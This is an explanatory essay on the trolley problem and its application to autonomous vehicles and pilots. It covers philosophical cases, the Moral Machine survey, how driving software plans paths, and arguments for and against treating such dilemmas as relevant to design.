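# Life-or-death dilemmas as a test for autonomous systems, and the example of human heroism

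## The trolley problem and the pilot who stays with the aircraft

A trolley case is an imagined situation in which every available action leads to someone's death or injury and the outcomes are certain. In the most familiar one, a runaway trolley (tram) will kill five people unless somebody turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1967. In the 2010s, people began applying them to autonomous systems, machines such as driverless cars and pilotless aircraft that choose their actions without a human deciding each one. They asked, for example, whom a driverless car should hit if it one day had to hit one person or another. Philosophers, psychologists and car makers still disagree about whether that question helps in building better cars.

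Pilots of failing aircraft have sometimes stayed at the controls when they could have ejected, to keep the aircraft away from people on the ground. People praise these pilots as heroes. If a machine flies the aircraft instead, it is fair to ask whether the same standard can or should apply to it.

### Foot's driver

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original trolley case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Catholic writers used this doctrine in arguing about abortion. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as a goal or a means. Foot wanted to know whether that distinction explains our moral judgements.

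Foot compared two examples. In one, rioters threaten a bloody revenge on part of the community unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it and can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. In the other, a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash must decide whether to steer it away from a crowded district towards a less populated one. To make the examples more alike, Foot replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. Anyone on the track he takes will be killed. She also supposed that the rioters hold five hostages, so that in both examples one death would save five people. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, yet they are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent person.

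The doctrine of double effect offers one explanation. The driver does not need the man to die, and it would be better if the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent person dies. Foot had once found this convincing, but in the paper she rejected it in favour of a distinction between negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver has a negative duty to the five and to the one. He cannot meet both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

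Another of her examples counts against double effect. Five hospital patients need a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong.

Foot acknowledged that a real tram driver could hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside to examine the doctrine by itself.

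### Thomson's bystander and footbridge

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned Foot's example into a lasting puzzle. Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020) traces both the name "trolley problem" and the footbridge case to a 1976 paper by Thomson. In the fullest early statement of the problem, *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she first gave the driver's choice to a passer-by. The brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. The passer-by sees five people on the track ahead and a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where one person is working.

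On Foot's account, the passer-by should leave the switch alone. Throwing it would kill one person, whereas leaving it would only let five die, since the passer-by is not driving the trolley. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it anyway.

In another version, there is no switch, and the passer-by is on a footbridge over the track beside a very heavy man whose body would stop the trolley if he fell in front of it. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong. They also said it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor to the clinic and give his organs to five dying patients. The trolley problem is the puzzle of why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some of these cases and wrong in others.

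In 1985, Thomson held that the person at the switch may turn the trolley because doing so makes an existing threat fall on fewer people and does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge, she argued, violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Philosophers still dispute this answer and its rivals, and Thomson later changed her mind about the switch.

The cases are deliberately odd. Frances Kamm, in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), compares them to scientific experiments. A philosopher builds a case in which one principle would permit an act and a competing principle would forbid it, then asks which verdict seems right. In one of Kamm's own variations, the driver is back on the trolley and has a button that topples the heavy man onto the track. This driver would otherwise kill the five himself, so Foot's account should permit him to press it, but pressing it seems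 as wrong to Kamm as pushing the man. A good explanation must therefore consider how a person kills as well as what he would otherwise be doing.

Thomson's paper noted that the driver is the captain of the trolley, and that the company has made him responsible for his passengers and for anyone else the trolley might harm, while the bystander just happens to be there. The driver therefore has a role obligation, a duty that comes with a position, which matters a good deal for pilots.

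### From trams to cars

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, identifies a forerunner of the debate about self-driving cars in a 1996 book in which Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, writing about machine morality, suggested that driverless trains might encounter situations similar to the basic trolley case. Newspapers began comparing self-driving cars to the trolley problem around 2015.

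In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan introduced three situations in which a car must kill either one party or another: several pedestrians or one passer-by; one pedestrian or its own passenger; several pedestrians or its own passenger. The best-known version appeared in the Moral Machine, the online survey behind *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). The brakes suddenly fail on a driverless car with people inside. If the car keeps going, it kills the pedestrians on the crossing ahead, and if it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills its passengers. In the survey's main set of scenarios, nobody is injured but survives.

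The outcomes in the car example are certain, as they are in Foot's tram case, but people decide at their desks what the car will do, perhaps years before the crash, and some of those at risk bought or hired the vehicle. Foot and Thomson compared pairs of cases to find the principle behind a difference in judgement, while the car example is usually used to ask only whom the car should hit. According to Nyholm, Kamm has complained that many of the car examples miss the puzzle that interested her and the other philosophers.

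### How an autonomous vehicle acts

A driverless car receives a stream of measurements, not a written description of its situation with two options to choose from. Its software turns those measurements into movement in four stages.

An autonomous vehicle first collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and detection software converts the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Basl and Behrends explain in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that this software relies on machine learning. Programmers supply examples marked with the desired answer, and a learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces the rules for telling a car from a piece of litter.

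The software then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. It usually predicts several possibilities. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb will probably wait but may step out.

Next comes the choice of a path. The planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and picks one, gives every candidate a score by means of a cost function. This formula adds up whatever the designers want the vehicle to avoid, such as collisions, harsh braking, leaving the lane or falling behind schedule. The lowest total wins. One way to include the risk to people is through expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over everyone affected:

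expected harm = Σ (probability × severity)

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, there is a 10 per cent chance of a collision with a severity of 6, which gives an expected harm of 0.60. If it also steers towards a row of parked cars, the chance of hitting the pedestrian drops to 2 per cent (0.12), but there is a 30 per cent chance of a passenger injury with a severity of 1 (0.30). The total is 0.42, so on expected harm alone the planner steers. If somebody has added a penalty of 0.20 for leaving the lane, to keep driving orderly, the total for steering rises to 0.62. The planner then stays in the lane, and the penalty has shifted risk from the passenger to the pedestrian.

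Finally, the control software turns the chosen path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second, and the vehicle follows only a small piece of the chosen path before the next cycle begins. Some developers train one large network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to path, which makes the stages harder to separate. A pilotless aircraft runs a similar cycle, but the task is harder for an aeroplane because it cannot stop in mid-air and wait.

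### What it means to test a machine with a dilemma

Foot and Thomson used dilemmas to test principles. Testing an autonomous system with a life-or-death dilemma can mean any of three other things, and the brake-failure example can illustrate each.

Researchers may use the dilemma to draw out people's values. They present members of the public with a choice facing a self-driving car and record whom each person would spare. This tests the respondents rather than the car. Bonnefon and colleagues did this with six online surveys of US residents, and the Moral Machine did it on a far larger scale. The result is a distribution of opinion, which may be a good or a bad measure of what people care about.

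Engineers check a design by running the vehicle's software through a simulated or staged brake failure and comparing its behaviour with a requirement written beforehand, for example that the car must use every remaining means of slowing down and must not mount a pavement with people on it. A failure shows them something to repair, such as a detector that registered the pedestrians too late. A dilemma is of little use in such a test until someone has decided what the car ought to do in it.

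Judging whether a machine is morally competent is more ambitious. A competent machine would recognize what matters morally in a situation and act on it, even in situations its makers never foresaw. Lin, in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that some driving decisions require a sense of ethics in addition to following traffic law and a safe path, and that this sense is notoriously hard to reduce to an algorithm. An examiner might try to measure moral competence with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with accepted answers against which a system is scored. A high score would show that the system agrees with the accepted answers, but not how it reached them or whether it would act on them at speed.

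Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A car that brakes hard for every obstacle may pass its design checks without any grasp of right and wrong, and a chatbot may give admirable answers about brake failure without ever controlling a vehicle. The Moral Machine includes doctors and executives among its pedestrians, and a majority could favour sparing the doctor even though no car can tell them apart. People do apply the results of one test to another, however. Basl and Behrends describe a proposal to combine the public's answers and program cars to follow them, which would turn a survey of values into a design specification. That step needs a separate justification, because the public may favour a bad rule.

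### The pilot who could eject

In one hypothetical case, a pilot's engine fails over a town and the aircraft is heading for an occupied building. Ejecting at once would probably save the pilot but let the aircraft hit the building. The pilot could stay and steer it into an empty field, but by then it might be too low for a safe escape. The pilot stays and dies. This is self-sacrifice, which means knowingly accepting death or grave risk to oneself for the sake of others.

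Foot's pilot chose which strangers the aircraft would hit. The pilot who could eject is choosing between strangers and himself, and if he stays, he gives up only his own life. That removes one of the main objections to turning the trolley. Thomson observed that the man on the side track "did not volunteer his life"; the bystander volunteered it for him, and so perhaps wronged him even if turning the trolley was permissible.

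Thomson returned to this contrast in 2008 with a three-option case. The bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto one other person, or turn it onto himself. She argued that giving his own life would be supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires. But if he would not sacrifice himself, she argued, he cannot decently sacrifice someone else. She concluded that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto another person even when he cannot turn it onto himself, and so withdrew her 1985 verdict.

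Shaver, in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), replies that Thomson has confused a flaw in the person with a fault in the act. A president who once dodged the draft may be in no position to feel entitled to impose one, but imposing it may still be right if the country needs it. Kamm objects that we may sometimes impose a loss that we would not accept ourselves. In her example, someone puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards one other person. These objections weaken Thomson's argument about harming the other person, but Kamm and Shaver both accept that a bystander may decline to die for the five.

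A driver is in a different position from a bystander. Thomson imagined a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead, one person to the right, and a path to the left that would kill only him. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down and kills them. According to Kamm, Thomson held that a driver who can save the five by killing himself has a duty to do so, and acts unjustly if he does not. So whether a pilot who stays with the aircraft does more than his duty depends partly on whether he is more like the bystander or the driver. He is like the driver because he is in command of the aircraft, but he may have done nothing to cause the failure.

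The driverless car that swerves into the barrier fits neither description, because its passengers die and the software that chose its path loses nothing.

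## The case that such dilemmas are irrelevant to design

Critics of trolley cases accept that driverless cars will sometimes kill people, but deny that imagining a forced choice between victims helps anyone build a better car. Some think such choices will be very rare or will never arise. Others think that even a correct answer would be of little use to a designer, and some believe that discussing the cases does harm. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, such choices could be rare and still matter to designers, just as airliners rarely come down on water but their makers still plan for it.

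### Four common complaints

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, collected common objections to these dilemmas in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). In his example, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or hit the tunnel entrance and kill its own occupant. People object that this is a false dilemma, that its outcomes are predetermined, that it assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and that its premise is unrealistic.

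Goodall largely accepts the complaints about options, outcomes and knowledge. A real car could steer as close to the wall as possible without touching it, and the child might move far enough to survive. Nobody could predict who would die in most crashes, since a drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. The car's information about the road is also uncertain. It might calculate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run out, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Goodall excuses the two-option format because it keeps the discussion manageable.

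He also grants that trolley-like crashes are rare, but argues that ordinary driving still involves ethical decisions. A driver who swerves a little to avoid a jaywalker makes one by accepting a small risk for the jaywalker's sake, even if nobody is hurt. Software must settle many such matters in advance, including how much room to give a pedestrian and how closely to follow the car in front. Goodall fears that people who find the trolley problem silly will dismiss these questions along with it. The four complaints show that trolley cases are rare and model crashes poorly, but not that driving software is free of ethical choices.

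Goodall still finds some use for trolley cases, because they bring out people's intuitions and can expose a bad rule. If a car must always maximize safety and cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would consider unfair. For most purposes, though, he would replace trolley cases with risk management, which is based on expected harm.

### Enough control to choose, but not enough to stop

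The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the argument from rarity in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), because even rare situations will eventually occur and the car's programming will then produce some response. He thinks a better argument is that every trolley case rests on two assumptions that are in tension. The collision must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to determine who is harmed.

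Himmelreich considers how a car might get into such a dilemma. If all its systems fail, it may be certain to crash, but it can no longer steer towards anyone in particular. He suspects failures tend to come together, so a car that has lost its brakes may well have lost other functions.

If a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a properly working car at low speed, the car may have time to choose between hitting the pedestrian and hitting a wall. The pedestrian might die, but the wall would probably only injure the passenger, so the harms are unequal. At a speed high enough to make the passenger's death certain, the car probably has too little time and grip to change who gets hit. Himmelreich says only that the assumptions "might" conflict, because whether they do depends on engineering facts he could not settle.

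A rough calculation helps to show how far the argument reaches. Suppose a car's tyres can slow it down, or push it sideways, at a rate *a* of 8 metres per second squared, which is near the limit on a dry road. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed *v* needs these distances to stop or to move sideways by a distance *d*:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

swerving distance = v × √(2d / a)

At 36 km/h, the car stops in about 6 metres but needs about 7 metres to shift 2 metres to the side, so if it has room to swerve around a pedestrian, it also has room to stop. At 72 km/h, it needs 25 metres to stop and only 14 to swerve. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, but it can swerve around her and hit whatever is beside her. So at higher speeds, a car can still be under control when a collision is unavoidable. However, if the car brakes for those 20 metres,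 it will hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h, and she may well survive. Himmelreich's argument therefore works best against cases in which both options mean certain death, and it does not rule out a choice between two risks.

Rebecca Davnall, also a philosopher, thinks even this choice has an easy answer. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), she argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip the road and how little the car can know. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip used for turning is unavailable for slowing down. If Davnall is right, dilemmas may still happen, but designers can program the car to brake without ranking its possible victims. Her conclusion assumes working brakes, so it doesn't apply to the brake-failure example from the Moral Machine.

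Most crashes involve poor human decisions such as speeding, texting or driving drunk, wrote Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specializes in automated driving, in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015). He argued that an automated car should drive carefully enough that dilemmas either do not arise or become less serious because it can stop quickly. This is a good reason to expect few dilemmas, but it does not settle what the car should do when someone else causes one, for instance by driving a lorry into its lane.

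### Knowing that a dilemma has arisen

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his co-authors object that a car could not reliably detect a dilemma, or reliably act on a decision about one, because it has only its sensors to rely on. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, a 2020 paper by De Freitas and others, describes arguments from such dilemmas as too contrived to be of practical use and rejects them as a method for making safety decisions.

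False alarms could be the worst part of the problem. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, give the example of a child standing alone on the pavement. The child might run out, but a car that drove into other vehicles because of that possibility would be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real dilemma arises once in 100 million kilometres, and that a very good detector recognizes every one but also raises a false alarm every million kilometres. Out of 101 alarms, 100 would be false, so a car that sacrificed somebody at each alarm would nearly always do so needlessly.

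This is a strong argument against giving a car a special routine for dilemmas. It is weaker against a planner that scores every possible path with the same cost function, since that planner never needs to recognize a dilemma. Walker Smith's remaining doubt applies to this planner too. Even if an engineer made a careful ethical choice in advance, the car could fail to carry it out because it misjudged what it was seeing or what other drivers would do.

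### Certain outcomes and a single chooser

Other critics grant that dilemmas occur. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids imagine a heavy truck that suddenly heads towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids insist that designers would be unjustifiably neglecting their duty if they did not prepare cars for crashes. But they doubt whether the philosophy of the trolley problem can help, and they identify three differences between that problem and the task of programming cars for crashes.

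One difference between these dilemmas and the design of a car is who decides and what they may consider. The person at the switch decides alone, within moments, and may consider only the few facts that the philosopher who wrote the case allows. A car's response to a crash should be negotiated by engineers, manufacturers, lawyers, ordinary citizens and others, who have time and can consider anything they think relevant.

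Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility. Nyholm later described the student who asks whether pushing a man off a footbridge would lead to prison, and the teacher who replies that this is beside the point. After real crashes, responsibility is one of the first things people ask about. When a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, Google admitted partial responsibility and promised to improve the car's predictions of how buses behave. Tesla denied responsibility after a driver died that year in a car whose sensors had not distinguished a white truck from a bright sky. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and the company offered her family a financial settlement. Responsibility may also affect who ought to bear the risk. Everyone at risk in a standard trolley case is equally innocent, but Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm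 both argue that a person whose recklessness created the danger may have a weaker claim to protection than a careful one.

The third difference is between certainty and risk. In the truck example, the car cannot determine exactly how heavy the truck is, how slippery the road is or whether the passengers are wearing seat belts. The truck driver might steer back into her lane, and the pedestrian might jump clear. These uncertainties can change the moral verdict. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would refuse to kill a pedestrian to save five passengers but might accept exposing him to a 1 per cent chance of death. A trolley case cannot show where between 1 and 100 per cent the answer should change. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) quotes the Moral Machine's creators acknowledging that their scenarios assumed both certain outcomes and perfect recognition of the characters.

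Basl and Behrends think that critics can answer objections of this kind by writing better cases. A case could give the switch an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley and specify the legal consequences for the person who pulls it. This is a fair reply to the claim that trolley cases must leave out risk and the law. But Himmelreich also objects that a principle for choosing between outcomes that are certain may give no guidance about uncertain ones. He quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles from four decades of work on trolley problems "can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". If she is right, adding probabilities to the cases will raise many new questions that those principles cannot answer.

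Himmelreich is also unsure that a verdict about one case applies to another, even when the outcomes are certain, because a change in the victims' ages or in who was obeying the traffic rules might reverse it. He also doubts that people judge well in such unfamiliar situations. These are reasons to distrust a list of approved answers. LaCroix, in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), argues on other grounds that treating dilemmas as benchmarks is a mistake.

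If the differences between trolley cases and crashes are as important as Nyholm and Smids believe, the trolley literature is a poor source of instructions for a car. Nyholm has since softened his view and now says the comparison is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences helps people see what matters in real crashes. He recommends it as one method among several. This is a modest defence, since carefully examining almost any bad analogy is useful in the same way.

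### Whose decision it is

Himmelreich argues that even if a philosopher found the right answer to the brake-failure case, this would not entitle a manufacturer to build it into every car. A trolley case concerns what one person should do, but a society needs rules that people can live under while still disagreeing about morality. He therefore sees cars as a political problem before a moral one.

Nyholm recounts that at the 2016 Paris motor show, a Mercedes representative told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Surveys had suggested that buyers wanted this in their own cars, but the statement caused an outcry. The representative withdrew it, and Mercedes said it had made no such decision.

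If this argument is sound, a correct moral answer lacks the authority to settle public policy. But legislators who vote on a rule for cars still need reasons to prefer one rule to another, and some of those reasons may come from thinking about particular crashes.

### How a car learns

Finally, Himmelreich worries that trolley cases suit only one way of building a machine. In these cases, an agent applies a principle and then acts, which resembles software with explicit rules. But much of the software in modern cars learns from data, and even its makers often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

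Heather Roff develops this thought in *The folly of trolleys* (2018), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She expects cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices with incomplete information. The car cannot tell exactly what state the world is in, so it keeps a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. It revises this belief after every action and every new set of measurements. A policy specifies which action to take for each belief. The engineers define a reward, a number that is higher when things go well, and the car tries to learn the policy with the largest expected value of

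r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff compares this to being tired while having a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant now, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early will give the writer more sleep in total.

A car of this kind makes many small choices while its belief is still changing, and never reaches the single moment of decision that a trolley case describes. It may slow down slightly, for example, before it is clear whether a pedestrian will step out. Engineers would have to train it to respond correctly to a trolley case, using hundreds or thousands of similar cases and rewards that already favoured the right response. To show how much practice a learning machine can need, Roff cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University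 who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate.

The engineers would therefore need to know the answer before training began, but philosophers do not agree on one. Roff does not think a survey of public opinion could settle the matter either. She adds that a car may still behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in its training, and trolley cases are by nature unusual.

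Roff has shown that engineers cannot teach a machine ethics just by giving it dilemmas. Her argument applies less to a planner with a hand-written cost function, which can score two paths during a brake failure without having been trained on brake failures. For both learning systems and planners, somebody must decide what counts as a cost or a reward. Roff agrees, and wants engineers to make those decisions openly.

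### Choosing for every situation at once

Basl and Behrends also begin with machine learning, but they reach a more precise conclusion. They imagine two programmers deciding what to put in a car's training data. One wants to leave out unavoidable crashes because the car will rarely face them. The other wants half the data to be such crashes because it is extremely important that the car gets them right. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even make it crash more often.

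Suppose both programmers want to save as many lives as possible, and have learned from the trolley case that it is better to kill one person than five. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a fleet of cars faces 10 situations a year in which it must kill either one person or five. If the programmers train it heavily on crashes, it always kills one, causing 10 deaths, but its ordinary driving causes another 1,000. If they train it only on ordinary driving, it kills five each time, causing 50 deaths, but its ordinary driving causes only 900.

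| Training | Deaths in forced choices | Deaths in ordinary driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on crashes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Ordinary driving only | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The programmers should choose the fleet that kills the five because they accept the principle by which a bystander should save the five. A trolley case may help them find that principle, but they have to apply it to their own decision, which is how to train a car for every situation it will meet. If they simply train the car to make the bystander's choice, more people could die.

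Basl and Behrends do not claim that real training works this way. Whether practice in crashes makes a car worse at everyday driving is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the system. If practice in crashes does no such harm, the second programmer can have a car that handles both well. Either way, their argument holds as an objection to inferring "the car should swerve" directly from "the bystander should turn the trolley". Trolley cases still have some use as tests of principles, which is what Foot and Thomson wanted them for.

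### Whether the discussion does harm

In early 2012, Walker Smith himself used a version of the trolley problem to warn engineers that a design question may have no single right answer. By the end of 2014, the question journalists, regulators and academics asked him most often was whom a car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

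Walker Smith thought the focus on such dilemmas was crowding out a larger question. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. Automated cars might eventually prevent many of those deaths, but some people will die in crashes while the technology improves. Waiting for safer cars and releasing them early could both lead to deaths, so society has to decide how safe is safe enough. For emergencies, he suggested giving weights to a few simple rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. Such rules would sometimes fail, but he thought this was acceptable to avoid delaying the larger benefits.

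Roff makes a similar complaint about social effects. Shops may use driverless vehicles to improve deliveries to wealthy customers, for example, while people in poor districts without supermarkets gain nothing. Research does seem to have stayed focused on crashes. Hölzer, of Hamburg University of Technology, observes in a recent article that the literature on driverless cars concentrates on trolley cases. But this does not prove that research on other questions has suffered, because a lively debate about crashes may have drawn people into the field who later studied something else.

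Some critics fear that discussing these dilemmas will put people off self-driving cars. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that a survey meant to help the public accept the technology has become an obstacle to it. People in the car industry have also complained that talk of trolley cases stifles innovation. Evidence from buyers could confirm or refute these claims about what people will do.

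The philosopher John Harris objects on moral grounds that careful deliberation and law should govern matters of life and death, rather than gut reactions to cartoons. He is also troubled by the idea of a machine that condemns particular people to die. Nassim JafariNaimi objects that the dilemmas reduce ethics to counting. The philosopher Allen Wood approvingly cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom she would save in a case with too few lifeboats and wanted to know instead why nobody had provided more.

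Allison's question is often the better one for an engineer, because a second braking system can save everybody. But asking it cannot help people who are already in the water. The Moral Machine researchers also believe it would be wrong to ignore public opinion about these choices, since people may reject cars that could save many lives. If Harris and JafariNaimi are right, running such surveys or acting on their results is a mistake, but engineers may still have to choose how a car distributes risk.

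### Testing ordinary driving

Himmelreich would rather discuss pedestrian crossings. A human driver approaching a crossing with a poor view decides intuitively how much to slow down, but a car needs a precise instruction, and every car with the same software will follow it at every crossing. A small difference in caution could add up to many injuries. Cars that learn from human drivers could copy their biases, because studies have found that drivers' willingness to give way varies with a pedestrian's race, age and income. The law can also create bad incentives. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could reduce its costs by making cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

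De Freitas, Censi, Walker Smith and colleagues build on this interest in everyday traffic in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), which proposes testing a car's common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. According to *Driverless dilemmas*, an article in Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. A uniform car treats situations that seem similar in the same way, and an explainable one behaves in a way that people can follow as a story of cause and effect.

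Common sense of this kind includes knowing when to break a rule. In remarks quoted by the blogger Adi Gaskell, the researchers suggest a "hierarchy of preferences" that might put safety first, the rules of the road second and the flow of traffic third, and say that a practical car must know when to violate the rules and by how much. For example, a car stuck behind a parked van may have to cross a solid line to get past, at a small risk of meeting another vehicle head-on. The testers would have to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable to get past the van.

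## The case that such dilemmas matter, and how often they occur

Defenders of trolley cases can accept much of this criticism. They mainly argue that car designers decide who bears the risk of a crash, whether or not they discuss it, and that imagined cases help them decide well. This argument does not depend on a car ever meeting such a case on the road, or on engineers being able to copy a philosopher's verdict into its software. Crash records now provide some evidence on the separate question of how often a car really has to choose between victims.

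### Choosing before the crash

A driver startled by an animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge him for that alone, because he had no time to think. Lin points out that programmers and car makers do have time, so they lack what he calls "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". In a 2015 radio interview on the website of Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, he called programming a car for a crash "pre-scripting the accident". In an essay on the same website, he concludes that designers bear more responsibility than drivers do for bad outcomes.

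Designers cannot avoid dilemmas by ignoring them. Lin imagines a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman if it goes straight, but only one of them if it swerves. If programmers refuse to choose between the two, the car will kill both. They could have the car choose at random, but Lin is uneasy about choosing between lives without weighing any reasons. They could favour the girl because she has more life ahead of her, but the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, commits its members not to discriminate by age.

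Lin also doubts that a car can always fall back on braking. On a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, braking hard may be more dangerous than steering around an obstacle. Handing control to a human won't help either. In some simulator experiments, people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to understand the traffic around them again, but a typical emergency allows one or two seconds.

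In another of his examples, a car is carrying its owner along a cliff road when a school bus with 28 children comes round the corner, partly in the wrong lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers 30 people including the bus driver and the owner, or it can drive off the cliff and certainly kill the owner. If the average chance of dying in the collision is more than one in 30, hitting the bus will cause more than one expected death (10 if the chance is one in three), so a car that minimizes expected deaths will drive off the cliff. Lin wants to show that a principle can sound reasonable in general and still have controversial results. He compares such examples to sending spiders into space to see how they spin webs in very low gravity, an experiment people accept even though spiders do not live there.

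Lin is right about responsibility. "Pre-scripting" fits a learning system loosely, since no programmer writes down what it will do in a given crash, but a company still chooses the training, sets the tests and releases the car knowing that some crashes will happen. It is less clear that designers should prepare by thinking about whether a car should hit a girl or a grandmother. As Basl and Behrends argued, designers choose one system for every situation it will meet, and the best system overall may handle some rare dilemmas badly.

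### Cases that never happen

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling answers four arguments that trolley cases have little or no bearing on which values a car's software should reflect. One, which he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument, is that the cases are irrelevant because driverless cars will never encounter them.

The usual reply is to describe a case that could happen. For example, a bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the car's lane, and the car must either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. Keeling finds such examples plausible, but supposes for the sake of argument that cars will never face a trolley case. The argument that such cases are irrelevant still fails, he says, because it also assumes that a case is relevant only if it will actually occur.

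He illustrates the mistake with the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an amount of gas. It describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law is still a good guide to how many real gases behave. Keeling thinks trolley cases work in a similar way. They show under ideal conditions how one feature of an act, such as whether it kills someone or merely lets them die, affects whether the act is permissible, and that feature also turns up in messier situations.

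Keeling applies this to a remark by De Freitas and two colleagues, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, Thomson's surgeon would have to kill the visitor for his organs. Keeling also imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the motorcycle and save them. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, but a rule that counted only harm would require it to ram the motorcyclist.

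This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can learn only from real situations. It is less fair to De Freitas, who can call avoiding harm the main safety goal without believing that nothing else matters. The example counts against a planner that scores paths by expected harm alone, since that planner would ram the motorcyclist.

The comparison with gases is also limited, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a similar way to check how far a real crash departs from a trolley case. So trolley cases may show that killing is worse than letting die, but not how much worse it is on a wet road with three other vehicles nearby.

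### Missing facts and missing risk

According to the Moral Difference Argument, real crashes differ so much from trolley cases, in morally relevant ways, that we can infer little about one from verdicts about the other. In its simple form, the objection is that trolley cases leave out relevant factors, such as who caused the danger or whether a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection. Keeling agrees that trolley cases cannot supply the whole answer. But he argues that if they show that letting people die differs from killing them, finding other relevant factors does not make that difference any less relevant.

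Keeling reaches this conclusion a little too quickly, because one factor can change how much another matters. Suppose the motorcyclist is deliberately riding at the crowd. Ramming him is still killing, but many people would now permit it, so the distinction that decided the original case doesn't decide this one. Keeling's reply shows that a factor found in a trolley case belongs on the list, but designers would still have to check how it combines with the others.

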